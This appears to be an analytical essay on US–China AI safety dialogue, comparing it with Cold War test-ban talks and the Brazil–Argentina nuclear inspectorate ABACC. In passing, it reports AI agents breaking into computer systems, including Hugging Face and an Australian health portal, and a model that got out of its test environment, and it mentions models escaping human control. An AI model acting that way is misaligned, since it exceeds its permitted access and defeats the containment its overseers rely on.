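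The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969 with a dispute of this kind over the word "strategic". Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover any weapon that could reach the other superpower's territory. That definition included American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but excluded Soviet medium-range missiles that could hit Paris but not Washington. The Americans wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range, which excluded their own aircraft in Europe. Both definitions sound technical, but each favored the side that proposed it.

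Export controls raise the same problem for the AI talks. If the remit leaves them out, the United States can keep them in force, avoid defending them in the meetings and still learn how China handles dangerous models. If the remit includes them, China gains a regular occasion to attack them and can make its help on safety depend on concessions. At the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Either remit could fairly be called technical, since a Chinese official could fairly say that the supply of chips affects who can test which models, and an American official could fairly reply that a meeting about testing is no place to discuss trade.

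MacCarthy and Schonander's exclusions balance such advantages, since excluding chips and American models suits Washington and excluding open-source models suits Beijing. The exchange is sensible, but somebody has to make this political bargain before the specialists meet.

Even a narrow remit leaves important definitions open, such as which AI incidents would justify using the new channel. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The best-known recent cases, including break-ins at the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, involved agents built on an American company's models. A rule covering only such accidents might, for now, produce more American reports than Chinese ones.

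In the same report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If the channel also covered deliberate attacks, Washington could raise its complaints about hackers who use Chinese models. Experts can describe what happened in either kind of incident, but expertise alone cannot settle which kind the two governments should have to call each other about.

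Such choices are more contentious when states expect the body to last. States find it easier to keep agreements when they expect to deal with each other for many years, but that expectation also gives each a reason to hold out for better terms at the start. A government that expects an incident channel to run for decades will care a great deal about the definition of an incident.

Despite these disputes, a joint body may be useful once it exists, because a mandate can favour one side and still leave both safer than they would be with no contact. The less favoured side can refuse to sign, so its acceptance is some evidence that it expects to benefit. Sceptics answer that the expected benefit may have nothing to do with safety.

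### Delay, intelligence and display

A government may attend talks to buy time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, while the conference was still in session, and carried out dozens of tests in two months. President John F. Kennedy later said that it had prepared them in secret for many months. The side that expects to be stronger later gains most from delay, so the direction of the AI race matters. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. On that trend, a slow dialogue would do Beijing little harm. American companies that want no limits on their work could also accept a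 slow dialogue.

Talks also let each side learn about the other. A delegate's questions can reveal what his own laboratories have not solved, and a shared test result can reveal how good a model is. Triolo thinks how long the AI channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. However, supporters of dialogue want some of this learning. Sheehan, for example, hopes each government will find out how well the other understands the risks. Whether a delegate's questions serve safety or competition depends on what he is trying to find out and who uses the answer, which an observer outside the room would struggle to tell.

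The charge of display is that governments talk in order to look responsible. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American resolution at the United Nations General Assembly the following year. Ding sees these steps as recognition that cooperation matters. A sceptic would say both texts were easy to support because neither required a laboratory to change anything.

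A government that has publicly praised a set of talks has a reason to protect them. The National Institute for Public Policy charges that Washington avoids confronting opponents who break agreements because it wants the arms control process to survive. On the AI channel, a government that suspected the other's account of an accident was false might likewise keep quiet for fear of losing the channel.

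None of these motives rules out a real interest in safety. An admiral can go to a meeting to study his counterpart and still want fewer collisions. The charge is strongest when a body produces only statements, and weakest when officers or engineers change what they do afterwards.

### Sceptics of the US–China talks

Some of the best-known doubters of the AI talks are only partly sceptical. McGuire said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. He thinks cooperation is harder because China, though behind the United States, is close enough to believe it can catch up, which is similar to Grieco's reasoning. Yet he also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and could serve as a confidence-building measure. He favours agreements that would constrain AI development in both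 countries, so his doubts are more about whether they are possible now than whether they would be worthwhile.

Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, objects to an arms-control framework for AI, but better data and closer agreement about the risks could resolve his objections, unlike Gray's. In the meantime, he suggests talks on standards, principles and guidelines. This agenda is narrower and more technical than arms control, so Lewis is sceptical of limits but somewhat supportive of technical talks.

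It is harder to say how many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that the safety talks themselves are a way to slow China down. China's official complaint is about restrictions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, and the protest in Geneva made a similar point. MacCarthy and Schonander's warning is an American prediction, and it concerns only open-source models. At the September summit, Xi called for continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. These positions are consistent with a government that wants safety talks but rejects controls on its industry. The government might also fear that the talks will lead to such controls, but its official statements would be unlikely to reveal that.

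### What the sceptical view predicts

If rivalry decides the outcome, joint bodies will meet when relations are good and stop when they worsen, however serious the danger. Sceptics can point to the break in US–China maritime talks in 2022. They can also point to new American chip curbs, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list among the tests of the latest thaw.

If rivalry decides the outcome, progress should also depend on the military value of the subject. Rival states should agree more easily on rules for ships that meet at sea than on shared methods for testing powerful AI models, even if the models are more dangerous. When an expert finding would affect the balance of forces, delegates should split along national lines. Supporters of expert bodies predict the opposite, so the 1958 meeting on detecting nuclear tests can count against either view.

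The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be a case in which a government knowingly gave its rival something more valuable than it received, on a subject with military uses. Ding cites American and Soviet cooperation to prevent unintended nuclear detonations as proof that rivals can work together on such subjects. It may be such a case, depending on what each side gave and what the other could do with it.

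A sceptic should expect each government to use the AI channel to report only incidents that are already public or soon will be. Starting with partly public information, as Chan suggests, would produce the same pattern in the first year even if both sides were sincere. A sceptic would find it much harder to explain an early warning from Washington or Beijing about an accident that nobody outside had noticed.

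## The case that experts need a political mandate

Supporters and sceptics of technical talks disagree about how far experts can escape their governments' rivalry. Other writers take a middle view, that experts work best when their governments have told them what to do. They think a joint body works well when it carries out a decision leaders have already made, and badly when leaders set it up instead of deciding.

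### Who decides what

Leaders first agree on the purpose. Two presidents might agree that neither wants an AI model to help anyone make a biological weapon, and that their officials should work together to prevent it. The agreement may be only a few sentences long, but it has to come from someone with authority over several ministries, because intelligence agencies and trade officials will each have reasons to object.

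Experts then choose the tests, decide what counts as a dangerous result and find a way to compare scores without revealing technical details that could be misused.

Technical experts cannot settle some disputes on their own. Suppose a technical comparison is reliable only if each side lets the other run its unreleased models. Measurements cannot show whether a better test is worth that exposure, so the delegates describe the options and refer the question to their leaders. If the leaders don't answer, the body will probably keep meeting but turn to easier questions.

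A president who has to rule on a disputed testing method can also ask for something in exchange, which is the kind of linkage that supporters of a narrow remit want to prevent. People who hold the middle view accept this risk because they think a body that cannot refer its hardest questions to anyone will leave those questions unanswered.

### The expertise-authority gap

Even leaders who agree on a purpose may have nobody suitable to carry it out. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 Asia Society analysis, calls this the expertise-authority gap, meaning that nobody who understands the most advanced AI models has the authority to commit the state.

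| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Department of Energy laboratories, for nuclear risks; security agencies, for cyber skills | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a handful of other institutes |
| Control what companies release | No agency has clear authority | Cyberspace Administration, which registers generative AI services |
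| Deal with the other government | Treasury leads the present talks | Foreign Ministry; Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs trade talks |
| Have the leader's confidence | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, has more experience of testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. Five leading companies let it examine their models, but participation is voluntary and it can only make recommendations. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

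An executive order that month also relied on voluntary cooperation, inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before release so that security agencies could test its hacking skills. The government can act forcefully, as when the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a restriction it soon lifted. But it had no settled procedure for deciding when to intervene.

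China's Cyberspace Administration has firmer powers over companies, but it mainly controls online information. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but lacks the technical staff to judge a model and the rank to direct the ministries that could act. It would naturally draw experts from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes formed in 2025. Several members test models, but the network itself does not, so CAISI has no obvious Chinese counterpart. American officials have done little to get to know these experts.

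Asia Society thinks the 2024 Geneva talks on AI led nowhere because the offices in charge could neither evaluate a model nor decide what happened to it. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. When leaders endorse talks without offices that can do these things, it says, they get "a channel, not a process".

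A simpler explanation for Geneva is that a new American president dropped his predecessor's project. We cannot tell from one lapsed dialogue which explanation mattered more. But the two are compatible, since an incoming government will find it easier to drop a meeting between diplomats than a programme of tests that its own agencies rely on.

Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years to build and to have several layers. Expert bodies would compare evaluation methods, while security and diplomatic officials supervised them and kept leaders informed. The two governments would also adopt a few narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with dangers both already recognise, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In the most hopeful case, they would then discuss models that improve themselves or escape human control.

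It is less clear which danger to address first. Asia Society lists cybersecurity among the starting points but calls it particularly sensitive, because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the copying of American models. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier, because neither government wants other countries or groups to gain such weapons. Yet the Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, which must limit what its experts could show a Chinese delegation.

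In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the force has 120 days to submit recommendations and that its three vice-chairs come from consumer protection, defence research and government personnel.

Clayton has made incident reporting by AI companies a priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Such reporting matters for the incident channel with China, because officials cannot warn Beijing about accidents that companies have not reported to them.

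### Ceremony over action

Joint technical bodies also need a political decision to carry out. Jeffrey Prescott thought the two presidents had not made one. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, published by the Carnegie Endowment five days after the September summit, Prescott (2026) wrote that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action".

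His main evidence was the contrast between a state dinner with Xi and the news around it. The heads of leading AI companies attended the dinner, but nobody asked them to negotiate safeguards. In the same week, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them got out of its test environment. Days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

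Prescott also doubted the new hotline. It might just mean that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier had agreed to pick up their phones in a crisis, which he compared to keeping direct messages open on social media. Or it might be a more formal system that neither Trump nor China had yet clearly approved. In the first case, the officials would have authority but lack technical expertise, and one who received a call about a runaway program would have to find someone to explain it to him.

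Other observers had expected less and were less disappointed. Some analysts told CBS News that the summit's working groups could stop disputes from escalating. In *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published by War on the Rocks, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote that the modest result was unsurprising because neither government wants to slow AI development. He thought the best they could achieve was to understand each other's positions better. He was more pessimistic about the incident mechanism because China struggles to share information and communicate during crises, and American reforms cannot fix that.

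Prescott wrote before the November meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent reported an understanding from that meeting on human involvement in military decisions. This is closer to a purpose that experts could serve, although someone still has to work out what counts as involvement.

### How Brazil and Argentina came to inspect each other

The Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is the best example of a political decision putting experts to work. It is the only nuclear inspectorate that belongs to two countries. Brazil and Argentina were long-standing rivals outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and in the early 1980s both were secretly developing plants to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched far enough, a bomb.

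Experts had suggested cooperation well before that. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) uses Brazilian archives to trace one attempt. In 1974 Jorge Cosentino, who ran Argentina's Atucha nuclear power station, told Brazilian visitors that the two countries could learn from each other's nuclear programmes and reassure the rest of the world. Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits in a memorandum to President Ernesto Geisel, who wrote on it that cooperation would be possible only "after the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned on the river Paraná. Argentina feared that the dam would leave too little water for its own project downstream.

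Three years later Paul Findley, an American congressman, proposed that Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants. The Argentine foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative.

Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dam dispute in October 1979, and the military presidents of Brazil and Argentina signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil stayed officially neutral but helped Argentina. Afterwards, the two countries' armed forces began to worry more about threats from outside the region than about each other. By 1985 both countries had civilian presidents.

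In November 1985, presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Iguaçu and set up a joint commission. Its experts met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, to exchange technical information, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Further declarations followed in 1986, 1987 and 1988, and the presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. Sarney could not go further because of opposition within the Brazilian military.

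His successor, Fernando Collor, shut down the armed forces' secret programme. In November 1990 Collor and the new Argentine president, Carlos Menem, approved a common system to account for nuclear material. The treaty that created ABACC followed in July 1991 and took effect that December.

The experts who drafted the common system had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. According to Marco Marzo, who later became ABACC's secretary, they were surprised that the presidents wanted a separate organisation. The reason was political, since the organisation would act as a buffer between the two governments. A Brazilian safeguards specialist compared it to cotton packed between two crystals. If Brazilian officials found uranium missing from an Argentine plant, one government would in effect be accusing the other, whereas a finding by ABACC would come from a body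 that belonged to both.

Inspectors check whether the material in a plant matches its records. Argentine specialists inspect Brazilian sites, and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that the inspectors keep their ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and work for the agency only during a mission, so they know the equipment well. They weigh material, measure it with instruments that leave it intact and take samples, which a laboratory in the other country may analyse.

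In 2020, inspectors from the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) carried out 114 inspections and collected 34 samples. Brazil and Argentina have 77 nuclear sites between them and split the agency's annual budget of about $5 million equally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, takes part in joint inspections under an agreement it signed with ABACC and both countries in December 1991. Marzo recalled that ABACC needed three years to persuade the IAEA that it was competent.

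Some rivalry may even help, because an inspector has a natural motive to find out whether his neighbour is building a bomb, as a later article in Nuclear Engineering International points out.

The makeup of ABACC's governing commission also narrows the gap between expertise and authority. When Dunlap described it in 2022, each country had two members, one from the foreign ministry and one from the nuclear authority. Technical staff can therefore take a problem they cannot resolve to people who understand it and have direct access to their governments.

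### Which came first?

People who helped to run ABACC think cooperation began with the engineers. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine director, told Dunlap that trust grew first between the two countries' engineers and technicians and then "trickled upward" to political leaders. Her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto said that technical groups had to make the two national systems compatible before politicians could decide to create the agency.

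Geisel's note suggests that political agreement had to come before technical cooperation, at least in the 1970s. Engineers were already in touch and had a sensible proposal, but a president stopped it because of a dispute about water. The groups that Peixoto remembered began work in the mid-1980s, after the presidents had settled on peaceful use as a shared goal. The contacts of the 1970s still mattered because they kept the idea of cooperation alive in both countries. It seems that technical contact came first, but political decisions determined when it could have any effect.

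ABACC is weaker evidence about rivals who are still competing. By 1991 Brazil and Argentina were integrating their economies, and neither had nuclear weapons. Both governments also wanted to convince suspicious outsiders that their nuclear programmes were peaceful without joining the NPT, which they thought unfair. The United States and China have no stronger outside power to reassure.

### The cost of waiting

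ABACC's treaty came 17 years after Cosentino's proposal and almost six after the Iguaçu declaration. AI companies release new models every few months, so a body that had to wait that long for a mandate could be set up too late. A government can also keep saying that the time is not right. Singer (2026), a Carnegie fellow, wrote, "There will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy", and urged both sides to begin in May because conditions were better than in 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

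Defenders of the middle view can reply that agreeing on a purpose is much easier than ending a rivalry. When Alfonsín and Sarney made their declaration, Brazil and Argentina still kept open the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, and parts of both programmes were closed to international inspectors, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*. Most of the trust between the two countries developed after the declaration. Trump and Xi could likewise give experts a narrow task without settling their disputes over chips or Taiwan.

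Experts also lose time when leaders say nothing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned before the September talks that key groups might not engage with proposals to slow the most advanced AI development until one or both governments called a slowdown a priority, or at least a possibility.

Without a joint mandate, experts can still meet unofficially, as Brazilian and Argentine engineers did, and each government can improve its own safety practice under Sheehan's parallel approach.

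This reply does not settle how much of a mandate experts need. If a short statement of purpose is enough, the two governments have arguably had one since September, so supporters of a mandate cannot blame every later failure on a lack of political will. If experts need more than that, the objection about time returns. Unless supporters say in advance how much political backing is enough, they can explain any failure afterwards by calling the mandate too weak. Asia Society's test is easier to apply, because an outsider can often see whether a delegation includes people who can test a model and people who can act on the result.

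### Signs to look for

The first delegation lists for the AI dialogue will therefore be an early sign of whether it will produce results. Asia Society is watching whether China sends Zeng Yi, a respected AI safety scientist who heads a Beijing institute. If he or someone like him attends with an official who has access to Xi, and CAISI's staff come with Bessent, the two sides will probably agree some procedures within a year or two. If the channel remains a telephone link between two politicians, it will probably fade when either leaves office. If well-staffed delegations with clear instructions still produce nothing, the sceptics' explanation would look better than this one.

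If experts need a political mandate, their proposals should go unused until leaders want them and then move quickly, as the idea of mutual inspections did between 1977 and 1991. It would count against this view if an unofficial group changed how laboratories in both countries test their models without any leader's approval.

Political support at the start probably won't be enough to resolve every later question. Even a body backed by a treaty, such as the Standing Consultative Commission, would probably get stuck wherever the signatories left the treaty's meaning unsettled.

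## Can experts settle a strategic question?

In 1958 the two Cold War blocs held expert talks in Geneva twice. In July and August, scientists worked out how to detect a nuclear test and agreed on a joint report. In November, diplomats, generals and scientists met to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack, but went home less than six weeks later without agreeing on an agenda.

Supporters of expert bodies expect scientists from rival states to accept some findings that their governments dislike, while sceptics expect them to divide by nationality. Soviet and American scientists did both within a year and a half.

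### The Conference of Experts

From 1946 the United States insisted that any arms agreement include a way to check compliance, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, diplomats from both countries suggested a ban on nuclear tests as a smaller first step. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Americans wanted experts from both blocs to design a system for verifying the ban before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems. President Dwight Eisenhower held firm, and Khrushchev gave in in May 1958.

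The American delegates were to treat detection as a purely scientific matter, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he did not expect them to need political guidance. But the choice of delegates reflected a quarrel in Washington, where the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, opposed a test ban. The team included the physicists Ernest Lawrence, who wanted to go on testing, and Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured a ban. Its chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral.

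Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, described the conference for his agency in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. He wrote that the United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania each sent their own, but by his account the three smaller delegations only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written.

For the first two days the Soviet side pressed for a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western side refused. This put its reputation at some risk, because Moscow had announced a halt to its own tests while the Americans were in the middle of a large series. The Soviet delegates then asked for a day's delay and afterward accepted the technical agenda. Scoville inferred from the delay that they were waiting for instructions.

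### Telling a blast from an earthquake

The experts agreed on four ways to detect a nuclear explosion: pressure waves in air or water, radioactive debris, a radio signal, and seismic waves in the ground. Together, these methods could identify a one-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT) in the atmosphere. A test deep underground traps its debris and gives off no useful radio signal, so only seismic waves can reveal it, and earthquakes produce those too.

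The best clue to whether an event was an earthquake or an explosion was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so every seismometer should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. If even one station clearly records a pull first, the event was an earthquake, but a push at every station could come from either.

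The method therefore needs several stations around the event, all close enough to detect the first movement above the background noise. The experts decided that at least five stations should get a clear signal, which would let them rule out 90% of earthquakes as possible tests. They then had to choose the smallest test the network should be able to identify.

| Size of underground test | Posts in the Western design | Posts in the Soviet design |
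|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | About 650 | 100 |
| 5 kilotons | 160–170 | 130 |

The Soviets had insisted on working with explosions as small as one kiloton. Scoville thought their 100 posts were obviously too few, because five of them would never record clear first movements from such a small event. The Soviets offered to add existing seismic stations, but the Western side objected that the host country could easily falsify the records. The Western team then suggested designing the network for five kilotons, and the Soviets agreed. Shortly before the talks ended, they also accepted the Western number of posts.

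About 60 of the land posts would be on islands, and about ten ships would cover the open ocean. Posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and further apart elsewhere. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be on Soviet territory.

Even with this network, 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more would remain unexplained each year. Inspectors would have to visit the sites and look for fresh tunnels or signs of equipment. If they were suspicious enough, they might drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

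### Why the Soviet scientists gave way

Scoville describes several occasions on which the Soviet delegates changed their position. In one case, they had claimed on the basis of theory that listening posts could hear explosions from far away. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the true ranges were much shorter. After some argument over the analysis, the Soviets accepted the Western conclusions with minor changes.

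Agreeing on aircraft was harder because planes that collect debris can also take photographs. The Soviets held out for several weeks, apparently waiting for instructions, before accepting that a country might sometimes have to fly sampling missions over its own territory with foreign observers on board. They also agreed in principle to inspections of suspicious sites.

The Western side compromised too. One Saturday, the two delegations argued from ten in the morning until after eight at night over how to detect explosions at very high altitude. On the next working day, the Western chairman gave up his side's demand. His Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, complained that his team had spent all Sunday writing papers to refute it.

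Before the conference, many American delegates suspected that Moscow wanted a weak network so that it could test in secret. Scoville and every Western colleague he asked changed their minds, partly because a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a network that ignored small explosions. This is good evidence for the supporters of expert bodies, because the scientists changed their opponents' minds about motives as well as facts.

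The Geneva agreement is weaker evidence that the experts acted independently. In October, senior American officials concluded that the scientists could not have agreed without a political decision in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The pauses for instructions support that conclusion. Most likely, Western data persuaded the Soviet scientists on the smaller points, and their government allowed them to concede the rest because it wanted a report that would lead to a ban.

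The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate an end to testing and a control system based on the experts' report, and he stressed that Soviet experts had endorsed its conclusion. Yet the Americans had still not agreed among themselves what they wanted. At the October meeting Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, asked whether the aim was to stop tests, to answer Soviet propaganda or to end radioactive fallout. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, replied that ending tests was not very important in itself. He wanted to find out whether the Soviets would accept inspection, which he thought essential to any disarmament.

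The experts had told governments what a network could detect, but governments still had to decide what to do about explosions too small to detect. John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, understood that a limit of five kilotons would need about 100 inspections a year and a limit of one kiloton about 1,800. Governments also had to judge the value of tactical weapons, which seismologists could not do for them. The army wanted these weapons, so smaller tests mattered to it, and James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, was reluctant to give them up.

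### The conference on surprise attack

The second Geneva conference opened on 10 November 1958. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy sent delegations, as did the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania. The Soviet team consisted of diplomats and generals, led by Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister.

The two sides had never agreed on a mandate. In *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (TASS, 1958), the Soviet government said that discussing surprise attack without steps towards disarmament was useless. In his opening speech, Kuznetsov called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. William Foster, who led the American delegation, mentioned none of these. He called the meeting a conference of technical experts and spoke of reducing the danger of surprise attack, whereas Kuznetsov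 spoke of preventing it.

Moscow did make technical proposals, for observation posts at railway junctions, large ports and main roads, and for aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the blocs in Europe. But it would accept the posts only together with disarmament measures, which Foster had no authority to discuss.

That restriction came out of an argument in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to confine the talks to inspection. The State Department and an interagency study group thought the talks would achieve little without some discussion of limits on forces. The study group, whose members included General Curtis LeMay, an air force commander not known for supporting disarmament, concluded that observation alone could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive surprise attack.

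Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, reported that military officers distrusted the promise that the talks would be only technical because they had heard the same promise about the test-ban talks. American policy had been to stop testing only as part of a wider disarmament package with monitoring in place. After the scientists succeeded and world opinion approved, the officers felt that this success had pushed the country into a halt without monitoring. Officials eventually leaned towards a compromise in which the delegates could study limits on forces but would have to ask Washington before discussing them in Geneva.

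The conference adjourned on 18 December without a date to resume. It had been deadlocked over the agenda since it began, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information.

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and American delegate who had also chaired the study group, privately had doubts about inspection as well. He told Eisenhower after the talks that he had grown more and more worried about it as they went on. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* gives his reasons. Inspectors would learn where American forces were and how ready and well protected they were. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviets would have gained much more than the Americans. He also knew of no way to monitor submarines carrying missiles. The scientists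 and officers on his team had come to think that inspection made sense only if combined with limits on weapons, since inspectors would have plenty of time to check whether forces had been cut.

This was close to the link that Kuznetsov had demanded, although he wanted far more than limits, and the Soviets had refused to discuss their own long-range missiles. The American mandate had ruled out the most useful technical conclusion. A mandate that excludes politics can therefore exclude part of the technical problem, if the danger comes from the weapons themselves.

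The July conference succeeded and the November one failed, apparently because Moscow wanted a test ban enough to accept a technical route to it but saw little to gain from inspection alone on surprise attack. Western firmness does not explain the difference, since the Soviets tried to widen the agenda at the start of both conferences and the Western side resisted each time. The Soviets gave way after a few days in July but never did in November. The subject also mattered, because the signal from a five-kiloton explosion is the same whoever records it, while a count of bombers on a runway can be used to plan an attack as well as to warn of one.

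### How the agreement came apart

The Geneva experts had data from only one underground explosion when they wrote their 1958 report, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. Hardtack II, an American test series completed in October 1958, produced useful seismic records of five more. American seismologists concluded that small underground tests were much harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought.

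According to another State Department record, Fisk, who had led the Western scientists, thought the new data much more reliable than Rainier's but still very uncertain. American diplomats presented the findings in January 1959. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider them and sent scientists to discuss them only in November. Many participants in this meeting, including both chairmen, had also taken part in 1958. The meeting was known as Technical Working Group 2.

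Fisk and Fedorov could not agree on their task. Fisk had instructions to update the estimates. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding, because the test-ban negotiations were based on it, and called the new findings mere views. His team objected that the American seismograph, a standard model designed by Hugo Benioff, differed from the one specified in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met the specification, including the Soviet one.

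The scientists also disagreed about which readings to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out all readings between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, which he called unreliable. He also left out two stations in California whose readings were much lower than the others. The Americans used all the readings. As a result, the two sides fitted different lines to the data from the same explosions. In both formulas, M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons.

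American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

| Yield (kilotons) | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |

The two formulas agree for an explosion of about 45 kilotons and differ most for the smallest tests, which were the ones in dispute. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 0.55 means that the Soviets expected about three and a half times as much ground motion from a one-kiloton test. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the lower magnitude given by the American formula meant that a network looking for one-kiloton tests would have to distinguish them from about 25,000 earthquakes a year. The experts' figure in 1958 had been 10,000, and the Soviet team's final figure was 3,000.

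The Americans also brought a new theory of how to hide a test. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity could make its seismic waves up to 300 times weaker, so that a 300-kiloton test could look like a one-kiloton test. An explosion in solid rock crushes the rock around it and drives a strong wave outward, but in a large enough cavity the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently.

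Fedorov at first refused to discuss this. When the Americans insisted, one Soviet scientist said a cavity would make almost no difference, and another suggested it might even strengthen the signal.

On every disputed question, the scientists divided by nationality. Barth found no sign that either government had ordered this. The American instructions did not require delegates to disagree, and no record shows the Soviet scientists arguing against their own beliefs. The Americans did not share a political aim either. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Albert Latter, one of its principal authors and an opponent of a ban. Bethe accepted a finding that damaged a policy he wanted, as supporters of expert bodies hope scientists will, but no scientist on either side accepted the other side's case.

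The sceptics' account fits 1959 well, and it can explain 1958 too. In 1958 the Soviet scientists helped their government get a test ban by accepting Western data. A year later, accepting new Western data would have undermined the ban. The quality of the evidence also mattered, because with only a few explosions to study, several readings were defensible, and honest scientists could settle on the one that suited their side. All the data came from American tests, so the Soviet delegates also had to trust the other side's instruments.

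Experiments later settled part of the dispute. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. The Americans had been right that a cavity muffles a blast, but it did so less than they had calculated. The optimists were closer to the truth about monitoring, and by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as governments had asked them to in 1963. This came too late to influence the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

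### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 Sweden revived the technical work in another form. At its suggestion, the disarmament negotiating forum in Geneva, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, created a body usually called the Group of Scientific Experts. Console's *The GSE Story* dates the decision to 22 July. The group's members, mostly seismologists, were to work out how countries could exchange and analyse seismic records on a global scale, but not to judge whether the result would be good enough to verify a ban.

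That omission removed the question that had caused the 1959 meeting to fail. Soviet and American seismologists could now design a data format together without either side conceding that small tests were easy or hard to detect.

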